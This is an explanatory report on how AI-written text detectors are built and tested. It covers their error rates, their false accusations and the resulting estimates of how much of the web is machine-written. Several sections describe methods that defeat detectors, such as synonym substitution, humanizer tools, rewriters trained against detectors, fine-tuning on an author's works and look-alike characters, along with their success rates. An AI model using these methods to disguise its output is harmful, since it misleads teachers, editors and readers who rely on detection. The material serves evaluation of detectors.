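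Emi and Spero describe how their company, Pangram Labs, tried to prevent this. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each human text they used in training, a language model wrote a "mirror" with the same topic and about the same length. For a four-star review of a café, the prompt would ask for a four-star review of that café. Sometimes the prompt included the original's opening sentences so the model would continue in a similar style. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" because these would have made the task too easy.

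Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 training examples for each type of text, and stayed below 98% even with a million in total. Emi and Spero say this is because most texts are so easy to classify that the network learns almost nothing from them.

Their solution was hard-negative mining. A hard negative is a human text that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written. They ran the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human documents and collected up to 10,000 of these mistakes for each type of text. They then had a model write a mirror of each one, added both versions to the training set and trained again. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving. Adding only the misjudged human texts would probably teach the classifier to call anything similar human, whereas adding the mirrors too means it has to learn what distinguishes the two.

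Among human documents held out from training, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. It also fell for emails, although the training set contained none, but the report gives the final email rate as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another.

A detector's low false-positive rate on held-out documents may not hold for other kinds of documents. Visokay and colleagues set an openly available Pangram model to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On real web pages used as a control, its false-positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. They counted every flag on a control page as an error, which overstates these rates if some of the text was machine-written.

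What a classifier has learned is also hard to describe. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) shows human and machine documents moving apart layer by layer as the network processes them. This shows where the separation happens, but it doesn't give a teacher a reason to offer a student whose work was flagged.

### Grading the amount of editing

Neither label from a yes-or-no detector accurately describes a text that a person wrote and a model revised. When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can at least try to find the boundary, but when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, there is no boundary because both contributed to every sentence.

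In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate how much a model had changed a text. They had models edit human texts from before 2022, using prompts drawn from a list of 303 that ranged from correcting mistakes to rewriting. They then calculated how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure was the share of phrases in the edited version that had a close match in meaning in the original. Finally, they trained a network to predict the difference from the edited version alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

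Three readers with a lot of experience of AI text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the more heavily edited one. Their choices agreed moderately well with the calculated differences. In sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, EditLens was right 90% of the time, compared with 73% for Pangram's earlier yes-or-no classifier and 49% for Binoculars. EditLens's score also seems to respond to AI editing specifically. On average, one round of AI editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI-generated texts by only 0.05.

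The score is a guess about a draft that the detector has never seen. Suppose that 80% of the texts that look a certain way had no AI editing, and the other 20% had edits that should score 0.6. The best single estimate for all of them is the average, 0.12, which is wrong for every one. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean that a model wrote half the words.

Pangram (2025) added this method to its commercial detector in version 3.0, which sorts text into four categories: fully human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. In Pangram's example, ChatGPT edited a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. Cleaning it up for a literary journal gave a score of 0.52 (lightly AI-assisted), making the language "more vibrant" gave 0.79 (moderately AI-assisted), and rewriting it in Ishiguro's style gave 0.89 (fully AI-generated).

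By version 3.3, Pangram (2026) had rescaled its scores so that 0.75 or higher counts as AI and 0.25 or lower counts as human. A score of 0.79 means different things before and after the change, so a school that keeps old results needs to record which version produced them. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports further progress on small edits and on texts that alternate between human and machine passages.

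A single score doesn't show where a model edited a text. A teacher might well treat an essay with one fifth completely rewritten differently from one changed slightly throughout, but both can get the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and separates the scope of the editing from its intensity. It multiplies the two to get the overall amount, which is 0.2 for both the rewritten fifth (0.2 × 1) and the light polish (1 × 0.2).

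Light editing may leave few traces of any kind. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used 14 measures of style, none of which captured the most obvious sign of AI editing, the choice of linking words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. A classifier that works from the words themselves can use this difference. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity gives scores that track how heavily a text was edited.

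### Human readers

People use some of the same clues. Emi and Spero mention overuse of "delve" and "it is important to note" as a giveaway of machine text. Readers may also notice that every paragraph has the same structure, or that essays follow the same formula whatever their subject.

Most people are not very good at telling AI-written text from human writing. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had participants (214 in total) judge 500 texts, half of them machine-written, in ten genres. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks were correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 88% for two automated detectors. Factual and highly structured texts were easier to identify than more complex genres.

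Participants could also choose descriptions to justify their answers. They tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but giving reasons had very little effect on their accuracy. This may be because many people also write monotonously.

Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who often write with ChatGPT can recognise AI text accurately and reliably. The statistician Ambuj Tewari writes in The Scientist that a panel of human readers can beat automated tools under controlled conditions, but that few people have this expertise.

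Experience is the most likely reason for the difference. Russell and colleagues studied people who regularly see text they know came from a chatbot. Reading more test texts doesn't seem to be a substitute, since the improvement during the TURING study was only 0.1–0.2%. Experience of reading student work may not be enough either. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes earlier research in which novice teachers generally could not recognise AI text, and experienced teachers did slightly better only on high-quality texts.

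A panel also helps, but mostly when its members are already accurate. If five readers are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 67% of the time. If each is right 85% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. Pooling ordinary readers' judgments would therefore not have closed the gap.

### Language models as readers

Since 2026, the strongest general-purpose models have been able to do the same job as expert readers without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 models a single document and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best models matched the detector made by Pangram Labs, where one of the researchers works.

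Unlike most detectors, these models can explain their verdicts and quote the passages they relied on. But the explanations do not always reflect what decided the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the first chatbots. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

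Separating prose from ideas also reveals a disagreement about how to label lightly edited text. Desai and colleagues' benchmark counts a human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. In one set, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the changes exceed a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human texts that a model had edited.

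### What the finished text leaves out

These methods examine only the finished text, not how it was written. Hans and colleagues state explicitly that Binoculars estimates how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced a text, which does not establish that one did. An essay would get the same score whether a student pasted it from a chatbot, copied it out by hand, or happened to write the same sentences alone.

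The methods differ in what they need besides the text. A probability score needs a language model similar to the one suspected of writing the text, and developers may not give access to such a model. A classifier does not need that access, but as Tewari points out, its training examples go out of date when new models appear. A person or chatbot reading the text needs to have seen enough machine writing to recognise it.

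Ideas are harder to trace than wording. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. The leading closed models identified the prose as human at least 96% of the time, but they recognised the ideas as AI at rates ranging from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Claude Fable 5.2. Even the best model had to infer the plot's origin from the finished story. To confirm it, an investigator would need evidence from the writing process, such as saved drafts or a watermark added during generation.

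## How often detectors err, on plain and on disguised text

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on undisguised text. They miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular writer, and they miss almost all of it after some kinds of rewriting. Published error rates range from 0% to more than 99%, depending on the detector and how the testers altered the text.

### Plain requests and imitations

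Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, in the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, five from each. All the passages predate ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely that a language model wrote any of them.

The machine texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read samples of an author's work and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. The same model then wrote a second piece on that subject from a plain request of a few words, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. This gave 297 pairs. Because the pieces in each pair share a model and a topic, any difference in detection should come from the imitation.

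| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain machine text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

On plain machine text, the three detectors made 3 errors in 891 verdicts. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-written. Of these, 16 were fiction, about a tenth of the fiction passages. An earlier Authors Guild test had found Originality.ai reliable on human text, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

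Imitation worked best in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but only 4 of Claude's 33. Perhaps the conventions of scientific prose leave little room for a model's own habits once it has a sample to follow. The conventions alone don't prevent detection, though, because no detector missed more than one of the 99 scientific passages that models wrote from a plain request.

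If the 495 passages were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence. But they came from only 99 authors, so they are not fully independent. If a detector's mistakes cluster on particular writers, the result can only rule out mistakes on more than about 3% of writers. The authors are also published writers whose work was freely available online, so the detectors' developers may have trained on some of it, and results for unknown students could be worse.

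Pangram and GPTZero can return a "Mixed" verdict for text that seems part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted these verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

### A test with much worse results

Layton, Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida reported much worse results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. According to the university's *Watching the detectors* (2026), they took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart of each, and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false-negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

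Two of the five detectors performed well. The researchers then asked the language model to use more complex vocabulary, and the detectors became much less reliable. Traynor concludes that nobody should use these tools to decide cases where careers are at stake, or to measure how much of the scientific literature is machine-written.

Both studies can be right, because Florida's wide ranges cover the market and can't show how well any one product works, and two good detectors out of five is compatible with what Epoch AI found. Other tests of the leading products on plain text also agree with Epoch AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to résumés. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their study reports essentially no errors of either kind for Pangram on medium and long passages. *Synthetic Sources?*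 (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 machine texts, although the human texts came from a public benchmark that developers could have trained on.

Free detectors can do much worse. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an open-source classifier called RoBERTa wrongly flagged 30% to 78% of human text as AI-written, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

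Very strict or very lax thresholds may explain some of the extremes. Length also matters. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words. The Florida researchers must also have tested earlier versions than Epoch AI did, and they tested only one genre.

The two studies also disguised text in different ways. Epoch AI's imitations fooled the detectors between 10% and 18% of the time, whereas the Florida researchers describe the detectors as basically useless after the vocabulary was changed. An error rate for disguised text therefore means little unless we know how the text was disguised.

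### Rewording a finished text

Simple paraphrasing reduced detection in Sadasivan and colleagues' 2023 tests, but it no longer works well. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine openly available detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human text. One of them, Binoculars, still caught 68% of machine text after one pass through a standard paraphrasing program, down from 74%.

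Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AUROC covers every threshold, while the other measure counts only machine texts that score above one strict threshold. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike, so fewer were low enough to be confused with human scores, but fewer were also extremely high. Shill and Nandi's explanation is that the paraphrasing program leaves traces of its own. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), paraphrasing by an ordinary language model also made text easier for a trained classifier to detect.

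Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced detection much more. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%. A synonym is usually less likely than the model's original word, so the substitution removes much of what a probability-based detector measures. Detection rates for trained classifiers fell less, but these had detected only about a quarter of the machine text before the substitution.

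A more deliberate method trains a rewriting model against a detector, rewarding it whenever the detector's score falls. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 study by Ranganath and Ramesh in which detectors caught an average of 0.1% of the resulting text at a false-positive rate of 1%. This shows how badly detectors can fail on text optimised to evade them, but it is weaker evidence about commercial products, because Ranganath and Ramesh trained their model against open-source detectors.

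Several companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one of them on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini produce three new versions of each abstract, two by revising the original and one by writing from the article alone. Before the humanizer reworded them, Pangram missed about 3% of the abstracts written from the article, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After the humanizer reworded all of Gemini's versions, each detector missed at least 96% of them.

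Some other humanizers are much less effective. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial tools that had each rewritten the same 33 machine texts. On average, seven commercial detectors put the probability that a text was human at 13% for the least effective tool and 96% for the most effective.

### Changing the model

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, changes how the model writes. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots and trained writers produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples, Pangram caught 97% of their excerpts, close to Epoch AI's result for fiction, where Pangram missed 1% of imitations. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on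 an author's complete works, Pangram caught 3% of the excerpts and GPTZero caught none.

The effect extends beyond literary prose. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), fine-tuning the generating model on social media posts reduced detectors' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Human accuracy also fell, from 61% to 54%, partly because readers expected machine-written posts to be formal, generic and full of emojis.

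Fine-tuning may evade detectors by removing the style that a model acquires when its developer turns it into a chatbot. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram classified most text from base models, which have not had this chatbot training, as human. These detectors may therefore respond more to the usual chatbot style than to any property that all machine text shares.

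### What a disguise does to the text

Humanizing a text may make it inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used a program to check whether numbers, dates, names and quoted passages survived the rewriting. Of the 33 source texts, 20 contained at least one of these details, and each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. AI systems validated the program without human annotators, and one of them judged that 16% of the program's alarms were mistaken.

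Most of the altered details were quotations, and many of those changes were harmless, because nine of the 15 quoted passages were things like placeholder text in a cover-letter template, which a person could reword without making anything false. Changes to numbers and names are more serious. Ten of the 11 tools altered at least one number or name in at least 20% of the texts that contained any, and the worst tools altered 13 of 56 numbers.

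Tools that evaded detection better tended to do more damage to the text, but the correlation was too uncertain to establish a link. The tool that fooled detectors least still altered details in 55% of the texts, so a user can damage a text while barely helping it evade detection. Heavy damage is not inevitable, however. A freely available humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in texts from US federal agencies, although it reworded two thirds or more of the quotations despite instructions not to.

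Similarity scores are a common measure of whether rewritten text keeps its meaning, but Wang and colleagues point out that a changed figure or a missing name barely affects them. Shill and Nandi used such a score when they found that synonym substitution preserved meaning better than paraphrasing, with an average of 0.92 against 0.87. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of the text that escaped detection may have been unusable.

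Fine-tuning did not visibly reduce the quality of the writing. Before it, readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that after it, those readers would choose the machine's excerpt for writing quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time. The researchers attribute part of the change to the loss of clichés and other features of machine writing that had put the trained readers off. Those features had presumably also helped the detectors. The excerpts were short and literary, so the result is little evidence of whether a fine-tuned model would get the facts right in a report.

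### Retraining detectors

Developers can respond by collecting disguised, or "humanized", text and training their detectors on it. *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces figures from a test of this approach. Pangram's detector caught 73% of humanized text before the extra training and 94% after it, while still catching all the plain machine text. On the same humanized text, GPTZero caught 35% and Binoculars 30%.

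The recovery may not last when humanizers change. Karr and colleagues used Pangram 3.2, a much later version, and it missed nearly everything their humanizer reworded. Yet in the October 2026 data that Wang and colleagues analysed, a humanizer of the same brand was the least effective of the 11. Detectors may have become better at catching its output in the meantime, though the two studies also used different texts and possibly different settings. Detection rates for humanized text can evidently rise or fall within months.

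Training against one disguise also may not help with another. RADAR, an open detector, was trained against a paraphrasing program that was itself trained to evade it. Wang and colleagues tested RADAR on machine-styled versions of the federal texts that the free humanizer had reworded. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the human originals, RADAR caught 5% of the humanized versions, which is no better than chance. Jev, a general-purpose model not trained as a detector for this test, caught 57% at the same false-positive rate. At its ordinary cut-off of 50%, though, Jev would have flagged 24% of the human originals.

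Some disguises need no retraining, only invisible characters or letters from another alphabet that look like English ones. These confuse a detector without changing what a reader sees. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, look-alike letters fooled the detector 41% of the time, but only 2% once the researchers converted them back to ordinary letters. Shill and Nandi also found that cleaning the text largely restored detection. This kind of cleaning cannot undo a synonym substitution, because nothing in the new text shows which words were replaced.

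Cleaning also protects human writers. When Shill and Nandi put invisible characters into human texts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 98%, and cleaning brought it back to 1%. Most earlier tests altered only the machine texts, so they could not reveal this problem.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts. The researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that second-language writers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. In all, 89 essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 were flagged by all seven.

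Liang and colleagues traced much of this to the essays' low perplexity. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate at which detectors flagged them fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained more machine wording.

Jiang and colleagues (not the SPADE team) got the opposite result with essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test. Their detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers. As Schnell explains, the studies need not conflict. Liang and colleagues tested general detectors on essays that the developers had not planned for, while Jiang's team built detectors for one standardised exam and tested them on that exam.

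Newer evidence shows that false-positive rates still depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts by second-language academics, using the records of a professional editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rate was 100% for the worst detector, 88% for RADAR, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.0% for Binoculars. The 0.0% is weak evidence that Binoculars is accurate, because Wang and colleagues found that its official threshold flagged almost no machine text in their trial data either.

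The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot show how much of the error is due to writing in a second language. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate on the same manuscripts from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. If unpolished English were the only cause of the errors, editing should have lowered both rates.

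Current commercial detectors do much better on human text in general. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in Karr and colleagues' study, and none of Epoch AI's passages. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). But Karr and colleagues did not study multilingual writers as a group, and Epoch AI used passages by well-known authors, so neither result shows that second-language students are now safe from false accusations.

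Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 9%. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues suspect that long words and academic vocabulary raise the scores. An academic style can mislead some detectors. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports one that wrongly flagged 76% of academic texts. But Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts, including those in theology. Unless theologians' style has changed a great deal, a better explanation for many of the new flags is that the authors had help from a language model. The link with academic vocabulary is weak evidence against this because the calculation mixed original abstracts with Gemini's versions, and Gemini may use more of those words.

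Some writers still say that editors' detection tools wrongly flagged their work, and they cannot find out why (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). In these cases, the detector may have misclassified human prose as machine prose, or it may have correctly detected a model's edits that the writer considers legitimate.

Detectors often flag human writing that a model has only revised. When Gemini revised the wording of abstracts from 2013–2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. The revisions went beyond correcting grammar, so the flags correctly identified machine wording, but some institutions allow this kind of help. If a policy treated every flag as misconduct, an author who openly had a model polish an abstract would be far more likely to be punished than one who had a model write it and then ran it through the humanizer.

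## What detector results show about one text and about the whole web

Testers measure a detector's error rates on texts whose origin they already know. To use those rates to estimate how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-written, a reader also needs the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts in the population the essay came from.

### One flagged text

Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a model wrote 100 out of 10,000 essays, a base rate of 1%, the detector would flag 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 human essays. A flagged essay would then have a 16% chance (95 out of 590) of being machine-written. If a model wrote half of the essays, the same detector would flag 4,750 machine-written essays and 250 human ones, and that chance would be 95%.

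Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, covers both cases. If b is the base rate, s the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate:

chance that a flagged text is machine-written = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of machine origin by s/f. For Schnell's detector, s/f is 19. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, which is again a probability of 16%.

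Lowering the false-positive rate therefore helps much more than catching more machine text. If this detector caught every machine-written essay, the chance that a flagged essay was machine-written would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of human essays instead of 5%, the chance would be 66%. Commercial detectors may do better still. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. At that false-positive rate, about 0.01%, a flagged text would have a 99% chance of being machine-written even if only 1% of all texts were. But a teacher who relied on that figure would be assuming that students' essays resemble those web pages.

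Rewriting AI text to disguise it lowers s/f. If the detector then catches only 5% of AI texts and still wrongly flags 5% of human texts, s/f is 1, and a flag is no evidence that AI wrote the text.

A second detector can strengthen the evidence if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two independent detectors like Schnell's both flag a text, the odds that a machine wrote it are multiplied by 19 × 19 = 361, which turns a base rate of 1% into a 78% chance. Visokay and colleagues tested for independence on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022. An open Pangram model and Binoculars jointly flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. But in recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that the Pangram model flagged. Requiring both flags would protect human writers but probably miss most machine text.

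### What "98% AI" can mean

Schnell describes an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". Most people would read this as a 98% chance that a model wrote the essay. The number could also be a raw score that the developer has rescaled, a ranking against other texts, or the share of the essay that looks machine-written.

Commercial detectors differ in what they report. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published by the marketing agency Graphite in May 2026, describes three of them. Pangram and Copyleaks report what proportion of a text is AI-generated, whereas GPTZero predicts a category for the whole text and adds a confidence score. A Pangram result of 98% therefore estimates how much of the text is machine-written, not the probability that the verdict is correct.

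Even when a detector's score is a probability, it depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on a collection in which half the texts were machine-written, and 98% of the texts with a certain score were machine-written, which is odds of 49:1. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, the same score gives odds of 49:99, or a 33% chance that the essay is machine-written.

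### From a text to a person

A flag directly supports only the claim that a text resembles machine writing. Concluding that a model produced the text also requires the base rate of machine-written text and the detector's error rates on similar texts. Concluding that a particular person did not write it requires evidence about that person, since the student may have written a full draft and asked a model to rephrase it. Someone else, such as the student's older sister, may have written an essay that passes every detector. Schnell adds that whether the student broke the rules is a separate question, since some rules allow help from a model.

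In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, the story's writer denies using AI, and nobody had reached a conclusive finding by the time they wrote.

The result shows that the story resembles machine prose, at least by that detector's measure. How strongly this supports machine authorship depends on how often the detector flags comparable human fiction. It also depends on how the journalist chose the story, because anyone who runs a detector over enough prizewinning stories will eventually find a false positive. Even a correct flag might not show whether a model wrote the story or heavily revised a person's draft.

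### Estimating a total

It is easier to estimate how many pages are machine-written than to say which ones are. Suppose that a detector flags a share q of the pages in a sample, and that the true share of machine-written pages is p. The flags consist of the machine-written pages that the detector catches, p × s, and the human pages that it wrongly flags, (1 − p) × f. So q = p × s + (1 − p) × f, and solving for p gives:

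p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers models have written, traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

If a detector flags 10% of pages and catches 90% of machine-written ones, the result depends heavily on its false-positive rate:

- With f = 0.5%, p = 9.5/89.5, or 10.6%.
- With f = 5%, p = 5/85, or 5.9%.

In the 5% case, a sample of 10,000 pages would produce 1,000 flags, of which about 529 would be correct and 471 wrong. Someone who picked one flagged page and accused its author would be wrong almost half the time. But the estimate of 588 machine-written pages would still be about right, because the formula subtracts the expected number of false flags and adds back the expected number of misses, without identifying which pages they are. The estimated share also supplies the missing base rate for applying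 Bayes' theorem to a single text from the same population.

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate on the web unusually well, by counting how many pages from before ChatGPT it flags. It is harder to measure the share of machine-written pages that it catches. Nobody has a labelled sample of the machine-written pages online, so researchers have to generate their own texts and assume that the detector would do as well on the real pages. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* avoids this problem by assuming that the detector misses nothing. In the first example above, that assumption would lower the estimate from 10.6% to 9.5%.

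A larger sample reduces only random error. With 10,000 pages and 10% flagged, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way, but a wrong value for s or f would bias the estimate just as much in a sample of a million. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different kind of classifier, adds that the flagged share must be at least as large as the false-positive rate, or the formula gives a negative number, and that the error rates must be the same throughout the collection.

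### Three estimates

Published estimates of how much of the web is machine-written include 10%, about 35% and about half. The 10% comes from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, where Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, analysed pages from Common Crawl. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, arrived at about 35%. They work at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps dated copies of web pages. Graphite's estimate is about half. Each team counted something different:

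| Estimate | Pages in the sample | Detector | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 English pages of any age from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl | Open Pangram model | A score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| About 35% | One newly archived English page per website, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| 49.9% | English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, published in the first quarter of 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Mostly AI (for GPTZero, a verdict of "AI" or "Mixed") |

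The age of the pages accounts for much of the gap between 10% and 35%. A crawl collects whatever is online, including pages from 2011 that no chatbot could have written. Dolezal and colleagues instead used the earliest archived copy of each page, so their monthly samples consist of pages that were new to the archive. When Pew Research Center looked only at pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI.

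Pew's two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were published after ChatGPT's release. The detector would then flag 35% of those pages and, by mistake, about 1% of older ones, which is about 10% of all pages. This check is rough because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

Pew's 35% matches the Internet Archive figure partly by coincidence. Pew's figure covers everything published since November 2022, including early 2023, when few pages were machine-written. The Internet Archive figure covers new pages in the first half of 2025.

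Dolezal and colleagues also took at most one page from each website, so a dog-walking service counted as much as a national newspaper. Small sites are the great majority of websites, so they would make up most of such a sample. This probably raised the figure, because AI text seems to be more common on small sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. They estimate that in August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

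Graphite's figure is probably the highest because its sample of 55,400 pages contains only articles and listicles with at least 100 words and a publication date. This leaves out shop listings, contact pages and forums. Companies publish many such articles to attract visitors from search engines, and a model can write them far more cheaply than a person can. Pew's breakdown by type of site fits this explanation. In early 2026, the open Pangram model flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

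None of the three figures measures how much of what people read is AI-written. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that, in an earlier Graphite study, people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. It also points out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl and that their articles are presumably written by people, so the human share of the web would be larger than these samples suggest.

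### A level rate of publication and a rising share

Graphite's estimate rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all crawlable pages containing AI text has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

Both can be true, because one is the share of new articles and the other is the share of everything online. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages, of which 100 are machine-written, and gains 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written. The machine-written share of new pages stays at 50%, but the share of the whole archive rises from 10% to 17% after one year and 21% after two. A steady share of new pages can't explain why growth sped up, but machine text may have become more common on types of page that Graphite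 leaves out.

The other apparent conflict is between Visokay and colleagues and Pew. Both used Common Crawl and an open Pangram model, a month apart, yet Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, more than three times Pew's figure. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes about two captures in five, including login pages and menus. They also adjusted for machine text that their detectors miss. They calculate that the detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of pages if they had included every English page and left menus and other clutter in the text. That is still higher than Pew's 10%, and the thresholds may explain the remaining difference.

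### How far the errors matter

Ordinary detector errors barely change Graphite's estimate. Graphite ran its three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged an average of 1.7%. It then had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed an average of 1.1%. With these rates, the correction formula lowers the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. False positives can't explain much of the Internet Archive figure either, since the detector used for that figure flagged almost nothing in samples from before ChatGPT.

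The correction matters more for Pew, which did not adjust its 10% estimate. Correcting for a false positive rate of about 1% would lower it to 9.1% if the open Pangram model caught all machine text. But Visokay and colleagues found that the model caught only 72% of the English machine text in one standard collection. At that rate, the corrected estimate would be 12.7%, although Pew used a different threshold and may have caught more.

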